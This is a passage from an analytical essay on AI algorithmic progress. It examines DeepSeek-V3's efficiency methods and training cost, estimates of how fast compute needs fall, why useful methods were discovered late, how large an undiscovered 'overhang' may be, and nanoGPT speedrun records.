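Latent attention is the most original of DeepSeek's methods, though it had predecessors. In 2019, multi-query attention reduced the stored lists by making the heads share them, with some loss of quality. Steven Byrnes writes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that later variants, including DeepSeek's, recovered most of that quality. Compressing a list with a matrix is old mathematics, so someone could have tried it in 2019. But it offered little benefit until around 2023, when it became common for developers to want models that handle long documents, so the delay was probably about a year.

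### Many small experts

Most of the saving in training came from the mixture-of-experts design. In a dense Transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. In V3, most layers instead contain 256 small networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to 8 of them. A further expert processes every token. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about

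6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much.

The main difficulty is that, without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts, and the rest learn little. Earlier developers added a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, which made the model somewhat worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead gave each expert i a bias b_i. If s_i measures how well the expert suits a token, the router picks the 8 experts with the highest s_i + b_i. After each training step, the program lowers b_i slightly for overloaded experts and raises it for idle ones. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, and s_i alone sets how much each contributes. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, replacing the penalty with this method reduced the prediction error only from 0.656 to 0.652 bits per byte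 of text. The score on GSM8K rose from 70.7% to 74.5%, while MMLU fell from 68.3% to 67.2%.

Mixture-of-experts models date from 1991, and Google researchers applied them to language in 2017. DeepSeek's contribution was to use many more, much smaller experts. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson and colleagues cite an earlier DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters that matched the dense Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute, a 2.5-fold gain. They prefer a sevenfold estimate from a Google model, and they think the largest gains appear in runs above 10^23 FLOP. Byrnes estimates a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts designs in general and perhaps threefold for DeepSeek's version.

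### Cheaper arithmetic and an extra prediction

Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. An 8-bit format has only 256 values, so the program must first scale each list of numbers to fit the range. A single very large number in a list then makes the small ones lose precision. DeepSeek limited this loss by scaling each group of 128 numbers separately.

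The H800 also adds up 8-bit products imprecisely, because it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. To limit the error, the engineers moved the partial sum to a 32-bit register after every 128 products. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. This method clearly depended on recent hardware, because Nvidia's chips had no fast 8-bit format of this kind until 2022.

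Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one, using a small extra network that DeepSeek can discard after training. In the larger of two tests, the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 44.5% to 53.7%, but the MMLU score fell by about a point and the prediction error hardly changed. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the comparison leaves out the extra training time. Judging by the number of parameters involved, that should be around 4%.

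DeepSeek also had to work around the slow connections between its H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Spreading experts over many chips means constantly sending data between them, and without special measures this communication would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled communication and computation to overlap almost completely, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

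### What $5.6 million paid for

The famous figure is a multiplication. The final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Further training as an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
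| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The reported chip-hours are believable, because dividing the training compute by them gives about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip during pretraining, roughly a third of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers and a sixth of its peak with 8-bit ones. DeepSeek published the model, so anyone can check its size, but not the number of tokens it was trained on.

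DeepSeek noted that the sum excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries and data collection. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth around $1 billion. The V3 run used 2,048 chips for about 54 days. If the report is right and the chips last four years, DeepSeek's hardware costs around $250 million a year, or about 45 times the cost of the run. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* mentions outside estimates for V3 from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, which evidently cover different costs.

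The cost of turning V3 into R1 became public only in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. DeepSeek put it at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American. Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster* reports a final run of 80 hours on 512 chips. That is about 41,000 chip-hours, or $82,000 at $2 an hour, so the total must include other runs. The $294,000 is less than a third of the $1 million that Epoch AI had estimated, and about 5% of V3's cost.

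The $5.6 million is therefore a fair estimate of what it would cost to repeat the training run once the method is settled, but it isn't comparable to what another company spends on research and chips in a year. Amodei raises the same objection to the claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions.

### Eleven times less than Llama

A more careful comparison is between final training runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from July 2024, took 30.84 million H100 chip-hours, 11 times as many chip-hours as V3. Sanderson and colleagues use this ratio as a rough compute-equivalent gain, but warn that the runs also differed in chips, data and other methods.

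DeepSeek's model and Meta's Llama both trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama uses 11 times as many parameters per token (405 billion against 37 billion), which accounts for the whole difference in chip-hours. By the usual formula for training compute, Meta got about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second out of each chip, almost the same as DeepSeek. So DeepSeek's low-level engineering let its chips do about as much arithmetic per hour as Meta's, with a design that would otherwise have run much slower on slow connections.

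The ratio of 11 also overstates the design's efficiency, because V3 was slightly worse than Llama at predicting text. On a standard text collection, DeepSeek measured an error of 0.548 bits per byte for V3 and 0.542 for Llama. At about four bytes per token, the gap is 0.017 nats per token, the unit used in the loss formula. According to the corrected formula from the scaling-law work, V3 would have needed around three times its compute to close this gap, which reduces the gain to a little under 4. This estimate is very rough because it extends the formula to such large models and to different text, but it is close to the gains of 2.5 and 3 above.

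V3 nevertheless beat Llama on most tests. The base model scored 61.6% on MATH against Llama's 49.0%, and 65.2% on HumanEval against 54.9%. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its training text, which would explain why V3 did better on those subjects and slightly worse on ordinary text. On RACE-h, a reading comprehension test, it scored 51.3% against Llama's 56.8%. DeepSeek ran all these tests itself, though under the same conditions for both models.

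### Amodei's cost curve

Amodei called V3's engineering impressive but its cost unsurprising. He said every leading company regularly finds improvements that have the same effect as more compute, usually about 1.2 times as much, sometimes 2 times and very occasionally 10 times. He guessed that together they cut the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year, though Byrnes and others doubt that rate.

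He compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 7 to 10 months earlier for "a few $10M's". With costs falling fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should have become three to four times cheaper to train by January 2025. He judged V3 to be worse by about a factor of 2 in compute, so a cost 8 times lower would have been normal. He concluded that V3 was on the trend at best.

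Two of the inputs come from Amodei himself. Anthropic has never published Sonnet's exact cost, and only his judgement supports the factor of 2. DeepSeek's results comparing the two models are mixed. V3's chat version beat Sonnet on the 2024 AIME, 39.2% to 16.0%, but lost 42.0% to 50.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults. Amodei also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China, a case that a cheap Chinese breakthrough would have weakened.

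But the calculation doesn't depend much on his fourfold rate. The table compares V3 with three earlier models. It assumes that Sonnet cost $30 million and uses the outside estimate of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.

| Earlier model | Released or trained before V3 | V3's actual saving | Expected at 3× a year | At 4× a year | At 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 months | 11× (chip-hours) | 1.6× | 1.8× | 3.2× |
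| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 9 months | 5× (dollars) | 2.3× | 2.8× | 8× |
| GPT-4 | 21 months | 6× (FLOP) | 6.8× | 11× | 130× |

After adjusting for Amodei's factor of 2 in quality, V3's saving over Sonnet is about 2.5-fold, which fits a trend of three- or fourfold a year. If Sonnet cost $60 million, V3 cost about half as much as expected. Compared with GPT-4, V3 is close to the slower trend, or somewhat ahead of it because V3 is the better model.

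Only the comparison with Llama shows a large departure from the trend, and Llama is the unusual model in that comparison. By these figures, Meta used nearly twice GPT-4's compute 16 months after GPT-4 came out. Meta chose a dense design when a more efficient one was already public, so much of the eleven-fold drop came from comparing DeepSeek with a model that was behind the trend.

### How fast the trend really is

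Whether V3 was on the trend also depends on what the trend is, and estimates differ enormously. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured what users pay for a given level of performance. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price on the market at the time, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025. Then they fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · time

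where logit(score) = ln(score/(1 − score)) stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast the price falls for a fixed score. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. On GPQA Diamond the price fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5, and on a mock version of the AIME it fell 11.7-fold, with an interval of 5.3 to 25.9.

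Part of that price decline comes from competition, since a company can lower its price by accepting a smaller profit. To reduce this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models alone, which any provider can run, so their prices should stay near cost. After also removing the fall in hardware prices, they found a remaining decline of about 3.2-fold a year on GPQA and 3.3-fold on the mock AIME, with 90% intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9. Both intervals include Amodei's guess of 4.

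This supports him less than it appears to, because the data measure the price of using a model, while he was discussing the cost of training one. Byrnes thinks companies achieved most of the price decline by training small models on the output of ever better large ones, which lowers running costs without making the best models cheaper to train. The data also include DeepSeek's models, so the fitted trend partly reflects the drop being compared with it.

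Prices have also fallen faster at higher levels of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. V3 competed in the upper range, so even a large price drop might have been ordinary.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given score fell 16- to 60-fold each year. It fits lines through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with the least compute. The older estimate by Ho and colleagues, which left out training after pretraining, was about threefold a year. At the faster rate, V3 was unremarkable, and its saving over GPT-4 would be far smaller than the trend predicts if the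 two models were equally good.

Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to popular benchmarks. One said that 16- to 26-fold a year was a reasonable, if slightly high, estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls. In a related discussion with Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, both sides accepted that threefold a year is too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

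Catching up is easier than leading, since a follower can read the leader's papers, train on its output, and already knows that the goal is reachable. DeepSeek was a follower in 2024, so a fast catch-up rate is the right comparison for it. Epoch AI guessed in its newsletter that software progress of all kinds is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Almost any drop in cost would be consistent with a range that wide. The evidence therefore rules out V3 being a break of several orders of magnitude from the trend, but we can't use it to distinguish a model twice as cheap as expected from one exactly on trend.

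### Known methods and borrowed answers

Outsiders can't tell how much of DeepSeek's recipe closed companies already had. Amodei predicted that American companies would soon match V3's costs without copying it, because they were making the same progress, but he acknowledged that some of its innovations might be new to them. Published work shows that V3 combined existing methods with DeepSeek's own. Mixture-of-experts models and 8-bit training were in the literature before V3, and DeepSeek took the idea of multi-token prediction from a paper published earlier in 2024. Latent attention, the small experts and the bias method were DeepSeek's own, though the company had described all three before V3 appeared.

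Meta's largest model didn't use a published method worth a factor of 2 or more. This is slow adoption, not overhang, since overhang consists of undiscovered methods. Slow adoption makes the first company to combine known methods look as if it had made a large discovery.

Some of the saving may have come from other companies' models. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can greatly reduce the compute needed. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. If DeepSeek distilled American models, other companies paid for part of V3's development, and its cost is a poor guide to what the first company to reach that level must spend.

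DeepSeek says that R1's success didn't depend on rivals' output, although its web data included chatbot answers. Amodei took no position on this. DeepSeek does describe distilling from its own models. An internal version of R1 generated much of the reasoning data for V3's final training stage, and the older V2.5 generated draft answers for ordinary conversation. The $5.6 million doesn't include the cost of developing either model.

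Distillation, or training on another chatbot's answers, probably can't explain the main saving. It helps a model with questions like those in the tests but should help very little with predicting ordinary text, where V3 also came within about 1% of Llama. The mixture-of-experts design explains that result without distillation. Distillation could account for more of the chat version's lead in competition mathematics.

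### Sparse attention

DeepSeek's next large efficiency claim came in February 2025 with native sparse attention, in which each token attends to only a selected part of a long passage. Sanderson and colleagues report speedups of 9 times for processing text and 6 times for calculating the gradient, and put the gain at about 7 times. But these speedups apply to long passages, and V3 was pretrained on sequences of at most about 4,000 tokens, so the method would have sped up that run by far less than 7 times.

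In September 2025 DeepSeek built a related method into an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, and cut its prices by more than half, while the model's scores stayed about the same as before. The compute needed to reach a given loss has usually halved about every eight months, and V3 was nine months old by then.

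## Why useful methods were missed: neglect, lack of compute or missing prerequisites

Meta chose a dense design for Llama 3.1 405B although a more efficient one had already been published. Developers who pass over published methods can also overlook ideas that nobody has written down. Such neglect is one explanation for a late discovery. Another is compute gating, where nobody could find the method, or benefit from it, with the compute available in earlier years. A third is a missing prerequisite, such as software, a dataset or a good enough base model.

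Each cause should leave different evidence. A neglected method appears at an arbitrary time, sometimes from someone with a small compute budget, and the older literature often contains something close to it. Rerunning it at an earlier year's budget shows that the gain was already available. A method missed for lack of compute comes from the groups with the most compute, soon after budgets pass some threshold, and it gains little in smaller runs. A method that lacked a prerequisite appears soon after the prerequisite does, and finding it does not require a large budget.

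### How much compute the discoveries used

The best data on compute gating come from Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, who listed 36 pretraining innovations that went into Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one he added up the FLOP of all the training runs in the original paper and, where he could, recorded the peak speed of the hardware. These are some of them:

| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the paper's experiments | Hardware (trillion FLOP per second) |
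|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (a way to build tokenizers) | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 329 |
| ZeRO (splits training data structures across chips) | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla's scaling rule | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | no figure |
| DeepSeek's latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | no figure |
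| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | no figure |

Vaswani and colleagues trained their Transformers on one machine with eight P100 chips. That machine would take five and a half days to perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP at full speed, and perhaps two or three weeks in practice. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these nine do the same arithmetic in a more efficient order or spread it over more chips, so their inventors only had to check that a few training steps ran faster. But some needed a lot of hardware for that short time, such as ZeRO, which needed 50,000 trillion FLOP per second, or about 50 H100 chips.

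Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. About half fit within GPT-2's training compute, and about half within the speed of eight H100 chips. He concluded that limits like these would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The innovations that took less compute are mostly the older ones. By Barnett's figures, 21 of the 28 innovations from before 2024 took less than 2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly what GPT-2 took, but none of the eight from 2024 did. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the FLOP used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year. Chips gained only about 1.3-fold a year in performance per dollar, so researchers were also spending more money.

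Researchers may have used more compute than they needed, so this pattern doesn't establish that a lack of compute delayed the discoveries. Five of the eight innovations from 2024 are DeepSeek's, and a company about to train a model with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as DeepSeek did with V3, has little reason to keep its tests small. The median for those eight is about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of V3's training compute. Training compute for notable models has also grown faster, at about 4.1-fold a year, than the compute behind the innovations. If compute were the main constraint on discoveries, researchers would presumably be working near the limit of the compute available to them, and the two would grow at about the same rate. The two growth rates cover different sets of papers, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

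The estimates also leave out failed experiments and early exploration, so the real compute use was higher, possibly by a lot. They do not include the earlier research each paper built on, or later work to confirm that a method holds up in large models. Barnett had no data on methods that closed companies keep secret, and he did not count anything done after pretraining. On the other hand, researchers with less compute could have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

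If only one idea in twenty worked and each took as much compute to test, the search for the Transformer would have used 8 × 10^20 FLOP including failed attempts, still less than training GPT-2. That would have been far too much in 2012, when even the published Transformer experiments would have taken about two and a half years on a single graphics card of that year. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM already shows up in runs of a few hours, so an inventor could have seen it with much less compute.

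### Careless comparisons

Researchers can also try a good method without recognizing its value, or forget it afterwards. Both have happened with pruning, which removes parameters from a trained network so that it takes less computation to run. In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 papers, nearly all published since 2010. More than a quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any earlier pruning method, and another quarter compared it with only one. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, and the most common pairing of dataset and design appeared in only 22 papers.

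Recent researchers had almost completely ignored work on pruning neural networks from before 2010, so they reinvented parts of it. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues reintroduced the removal of the smallest weights, which Janowsky had described in 1989. In 2018 another group revived a 1997 technique, and in 2019 a third brought back a 1989 rule for scoring weights. These are the clearest cases of neglect because there is no need to guess whether the ideas could have been found earlier. They had been published, and hardly anyone used them for decades. The loss was probably small for most of that time, since few networks were large enough to be worth shrinking. Even now, as Blalock and colleagues found, pruning generally helps less than switching to a better network design.

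Metric learning is an example of a field affected by weak baselines. It trains a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for recognizing faces or searching for products. Papers in the field often reported that a new loss function had more than doubled the accuracy of the 2006 contrastive loss. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) retested 13 loss functions published between 2006 and 2019, using the same network and the same automated search for good settings for each, and running each final version ten times.

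The old and new losses performed about equally well. On photographs of 200 kinds of bird, the 2006 loss did best on one standard measure, how often the most similar image shows the right kind of bird. It scored 68.1%, against 67.7% for the best newer method. On photographs of cars, the newer losses led by 85.5% to 81.8%.

Most of the claimed progress came from comparing new losses with poor implementations of the old ones. Some of the old losses' low scores seem to come from a 2016 paper. For one loss, the paper's code compared only half as many pairs of images as there were images in a batch, so with a batch of 32 it would have used 16 of the 496 possible pairs. For the other classic loss, it set an important constant to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Later researchers mostly cited these results instead of running the old losses themselves.

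Similar problems affect language models. Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 published changes to the Transformer under identical conditions and found that most gave no improvement. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) did the same for 20 newer changes in models with 1.2 billion parameters. Two passed the strictest statistical test, but one of them broke down at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts, between training steps 2,800 and 3,500.

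Claimed gains from new optimizers have held up equally poorly. The developers of LAMB, an optimizer designed for very large batches, claimed that it beat Adam on batches of 16,384 examples or more. According to *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021), a well-tuned Adam reached a loss of 1.277 at a batch size of 32,768, against 1.342 for LAMB. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and traced many of the claimed gains over AdamW to insufficient tuning of AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the largest remaining gain was 1.1-fold, less than the 1.3-fold gain that Muon's developers measured on a model of similar size.

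Weak baselines exaggerate progress, and they can also delay the adoption of useful methods. When most reported gains are false, a developer with limited compute has good reason to ignore nearly all of them, and will ignore the real ones too. A badly tuned test can also make a good method look bad. The group that added momentum to a Muon-like optimizer in 2022 reported that it performed worse than a standard one, and the method was overlooked for two more years.

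### The hardware lottery

In her essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) argued that an idea often wins because it suits the chips and software of its time, even if other ideas are better. Her oldest example is Charles Babbage's mechanical computer of the 1830s, which failed largely because workshops could not make its parts precisely enough. Engineers built working electronic machines on similar principles a century later.

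Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had the basic training procedure and the convolutional design by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that both require. Graphics chips, which companies developed for video games, were very good at them. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later another group did the same job with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

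In the hardware lottery, a lack of compute leads to neglect. Neural networks failed at first for lack of suitable chips, but people blamed the idea, and it went out of fashion. Research fashions change more slowly than hardware, so an idea can stay neglected after suitable chips exist. The detour through layer-by-layer pretraining was partly a fashion of this kind.

The Transformer may have won this lottery, since recurrent networks trained in parallel achieved competitive results in *ParaRNN*. Hooker suggested the capsule network as a current loser, because this image-recognition design relies on operations that run slowly on today's chips. Nobody knows whether it would do better on chips built for it. She warned that as companies build chips specialized for the networks they already use, trying anything different becomes more expensive.

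A method that needs different chips isn't part of an algorithmic overhang, however good it is. The hardware lottery therefore explains some late discoveries without implying that a large gain is available on today's machines.

### Waiting for software, data or a better model

Software can delay a method as much as hardware can. Hooker notes that for decades AI researchers worked mainly in LISP and Prolog, languages designed for logical reasoning that made neural networks awkward to write. Matlab made this easier when researchers adopted it in the 1990s, and Torch and similar libraries followed in the 2000s. Today's libraries also calculate gradients automatically, which would help anyone reinventing batch normalization avoid the mistake that made Ioffe and Szegedy's first models blow up.

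The best web-text filter and reinforcement learning for reasoning were delayed until better models existed, and 8-bit training was delayed until Nvidia released its 2022 chips. The paper Barnett lists for large-scale 8-bit training came out in October 2023. Residual connections and the Transformer each appeared within a year of their last prerequisite.

These short waits are weaker evidence than they look. Almost every method uses something recent, so working backwards from a discovery will almost always turn up a "last prerequisite" just before it. A better test is whether the method works without the supposed prerequisite. Fixup and the scaled tanh both replaced normalization with tools that existed by 2015, so the Transformer may not have needed layer normalization, though it was convenient. If it didn't, the Transformer was possible from about December 2015, when residual connections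 appeared, rather than July 2016, and the delay grows from eleven months to eighteen.

The date could move back further if the imaginary inventor also came up with residual connections. The more steps we allow the inventor to take at once, the earlier the date and the larger the apparent overhang.

### The argument that someone would have found it

A common reply to claims of a large overhang, and the one Cotra's reasoning follows, is that someone would already have found a far better method, given how many people are looking and how much money is at stake. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes associates this reply with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects fairly gradual AI progress. Byrnes believes that a different kind of algorithm, closer to the brain's, could train a human-level AI on something like one gaming graphics card.

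Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come many years earlier, but he gives some exceptions. These are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which puts more of the wood where the batter usually hits the ball, and arguably nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved math problem with a $1 million prize. The long failure to solve it doesn't prove that a solution must be complicated, since many proofs look simple once someone has found them. His strongest evidence is the brain, which shows that a very different and very capable learning algorithm exists.

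The everyday inventions are only loosely comparable to AI. Few people made a living from improving suitcases, and before Bitcoin existed, hardly anyone knew that it would be valuable. The baseball bat is a better example, because professional teams spend heavily on small advantages. Chain reactions are the weakest example, because physicists discovered fission in December 1938 and had a working reactor four years later. Byrnes anticipates this objection and replies that a gap in understanding may be holding up AI in the same way. That is possible, but it would make his example one of a missing prerequisite rather than neglect, and nobody knows how hard the prerequisite for AI would be to find.

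A simple model shows when Christiano's argument should hold. Suppose that n groups could test an idea, that each has a probability p of trying it in a given year, and that a group that tries it has a probability q of noticing that it works. The expected wait is then about

1/(n × p × q) years

With 50 groups, p = 2% and q = 50%, the wait is two years. It rises to 20 years if only five groups can run the experiment, and falls to about five weeks if 1,000 can. Weak baselines and bad tuning lower q, and fashion lowers p. The formula assumes that the groups choose independently. If they all follow the same published recipe, as developers did with Kaplan's scaling rule, a thousand groups may not find the method much sooner than one would.

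The argument is therefore strong for ideas that take few resources to test, are easy to recognize and are close to what many people are doing, and weak for the rest. It can't rule out a brain-like algorithm, because few groups are working on one and it may show no benefit until it is nearly complete.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that researchers will have a clumsy form of a new method, which works only with much more compute, before they have the efficient one. Large clusters already exist, so someone would run the clumsy form on one, probably more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. This argument doesn't depend on the idea being easy. The commenter added that a 30-page guide could explain much of what makes today's language models work, yet those ideas took many years to develop.

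Past cases mostly support the claim that weak versions of a method come before strong ones. Attention existed for three years before the Transformer, and STaR came two and a half years before o1. But these early versions did not look like warnings. Few people would have guessed from STaR's weak results in mathematics that the approach would later match strong competition students.

### Sorting the cases

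Missing prerequisites and lack of compute delay the date when a method first becomes feasible. Any delay after that date can only come from neglect or ordinary development, and the table separates the two. The dates and causes are judgements based on the evidence for each case. The gains are only roughly comparable because they were measured in different ways.

| Method | Earliest feasible date | What it waited for until then | Found | Main cause of the delay after that | Gain at the compute of the time |
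|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-scaled starting weights | 2006 | compute, and interest in deep networks | 2010 | neglect | small on real data |
| Batch normalization | 2006 | interest in deep networks | 2015 | neglect | 2.3×, or 14× with other changes |
| Residual connections | February 2015 | normalization and good starting weights | December 2015 | ordinary development | large at 34 layers, none at 18 |
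| Transformer | July 2016 | layer normalization | June 2017 | ordinary development | 20× or more over recurrent networks |
| Better web text for open datasets | 2019 or earlier | unclear | 2022–2023 | neglect | 2–3× |
| Compute-optimal scaling | 2020 | large enough training runs | March 2022 | neglect (a copied rule) | 1.6–3× |
| Muon | 2019 | large batches | 2024 | neglect | 1.1–1.3× |
| 8-bit training | 2022 | suitable chips | October 2023 | ordinary development | up to 2× |
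| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | probably 2023 | a better base model | September 2024 | mostly ordinary development | about 3× from training alone |

Neglect is the main cause in five of the nine cases, with delays of two to nine years. Lack of compute mostly explains why a method wasn't worth having earlier, and it doesn't account for any long delay by itself.

The Transformer, which gave the largest gain, appeared within a year or two of becoming possible. The neglected methods were worth a factor of 3 or less, except for batch normalization. Other remedies could have provided part of batch normalization's gain, and it dates from a time when far fewer people worked on neural networks. This pattern is roughly what Christiano's argument implies, that people find big improvements quickly and overlook small ones. But the table can't include a method that nobody has found yet, so it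 is weak evidence on whether a tenfold gain is still missing.

Web text is the hardest case for the argument because thousands of researchers could have afforded the experiments. But if companies found the gain sooner and kept it secret, much of the delay existed only in public research.

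## How large the stock of undiscovered methods may be

People who have tried to estimate how much the undiscovered methods are worth disagree by many orders of magnitude.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes two schools of thought. One holds that when people try to do something with machine learning, they very quickly get close to the best efficiency that the available data and hardware allow. The other holds that a very large number of improvements remain undiscovered, that finding them would take many thousands of person-years, and that together they would raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

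In 2018, Christiano gave a concrete version of the near-ceiling view. He guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and software tools of 2017 but none of its AI methods, could nearly match the state of the art within three years, or 60 person-years of work. Byrnes mostly agrees, but he thinks a new paradigm, which does something different instead of doing the same thing more efficiently, can stay undiscovered for a long time.

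With this exception, the near-ceiling view is compatible with a very large overhang. Replacing today's language models may yield large gains even if improving them yields little, so the evidence on improvements and on replacements should be considered separately.

### What language models have gained since 2018

Byrnes takes the Transformer and the corrected scaling rule as given and estimates the efficiency gains from what researchers have since added to the core learning method. He credits mixture-of-experts designs with a factor of 2 or 3, five smaller refinements together with less than 1.5, and tricks that Gundlach and colleagues did not examine, such as Muon, with about 2. The upper values multiply to 9, so he puts the total gain since 2018 at a factor of under 10, or about 30% a year. He first guessed 3 to 5, then raised the estimate after commenters pointed out methods he had left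 out. He says he has never trained a language model.

He accepts that engineers also find many ways to get more out of a given chip, but these have hard limits. A chip can't run above 100% of its peak speed, and a number can't take up less than one bit. One commenter listed five large training systems from 2019 to 2025, all of which achieved between 30% and 55% of peak speed. Perfect use of the chips would therefore make such systems 2 to 3 times faster. Developers have to work hard just to keep the share from falling as their clusters grow.

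Amodei's guess of a fourfold gain every year would instead strongly favor the large-stock view, because it compounds to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects double counting. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' peak speed, fall to 40% when it buys more chips because connections are slower, and then work its way back to 60%. It might record that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although only the number of chips has changed compared with the start. This may explain part of the difference, but Amodei, unlike Byrnes, knows what his company has found in secret.

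Another commenter pointed to a possible sign of such secrets. DeepMind's 2021 Gopher models used about a tenth as much compute as two families of open models from 2023 to reach the same HellaSwag scores, even though Gopher followed the faulty scaling rule. Byrnes replied that the training data could explain this, since Gopher's data included about 20 times as much text from books. Either way, the open developers of 2023 were well behind DeepMind's 2021 work, so published methods may be a poor guide to how much is still undiscovered.

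The count of under 10 also leaves out better training data and reinforcement learning. Byrnes considers both important, but thinks "efficiency" is a poor measure of what reinforcement learning changes. A commenter objected that a small model with reasoning training can match a much larger one without it, which is what a compute-equivalent gain means. The objection seems right. On tests of reasoning, the gain since 2018 must be much larger than 10, though the separate gains overlap too much to multiply. The history of language models supports the near-ceiling view only if reinforcement learning and better data count as something other than efficiency gains.

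### A fixed task on fixed hardware

The nanoGPT speedrun, the public contest where Muon first succeeded, allows a more direct measurement. Contestants train a language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on held-out FineWeb text falls to 3.28, which corresponds to a typical probability of one in 27 for the right token. They may change almost anything except the text, and the fastest run holds the record. The contest started from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which took 45 minutes in May 2024.

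The NanoGPT speedrun record was down to about 3 minutes by January 2025 and then hardly moved until July. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, it then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by March 2026, when the time was about 86 seconds. In June, Wang (2026) announced a time of 77.34 seconds from an automated research system at the company Recursive, 35 times as fast as the starting time.

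The speedup per record has shrunk greatly. The first two rows of the table use times from Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's own list, and the last row uses METR's figures.

| Records | Period | Time at the end | Speedup over the period | Average per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 12 | May to November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | 8.9× | 22% |
| 13 to 21 | November 2024 to January 2025 | 2.93 minutes | 1.7× | 6% |
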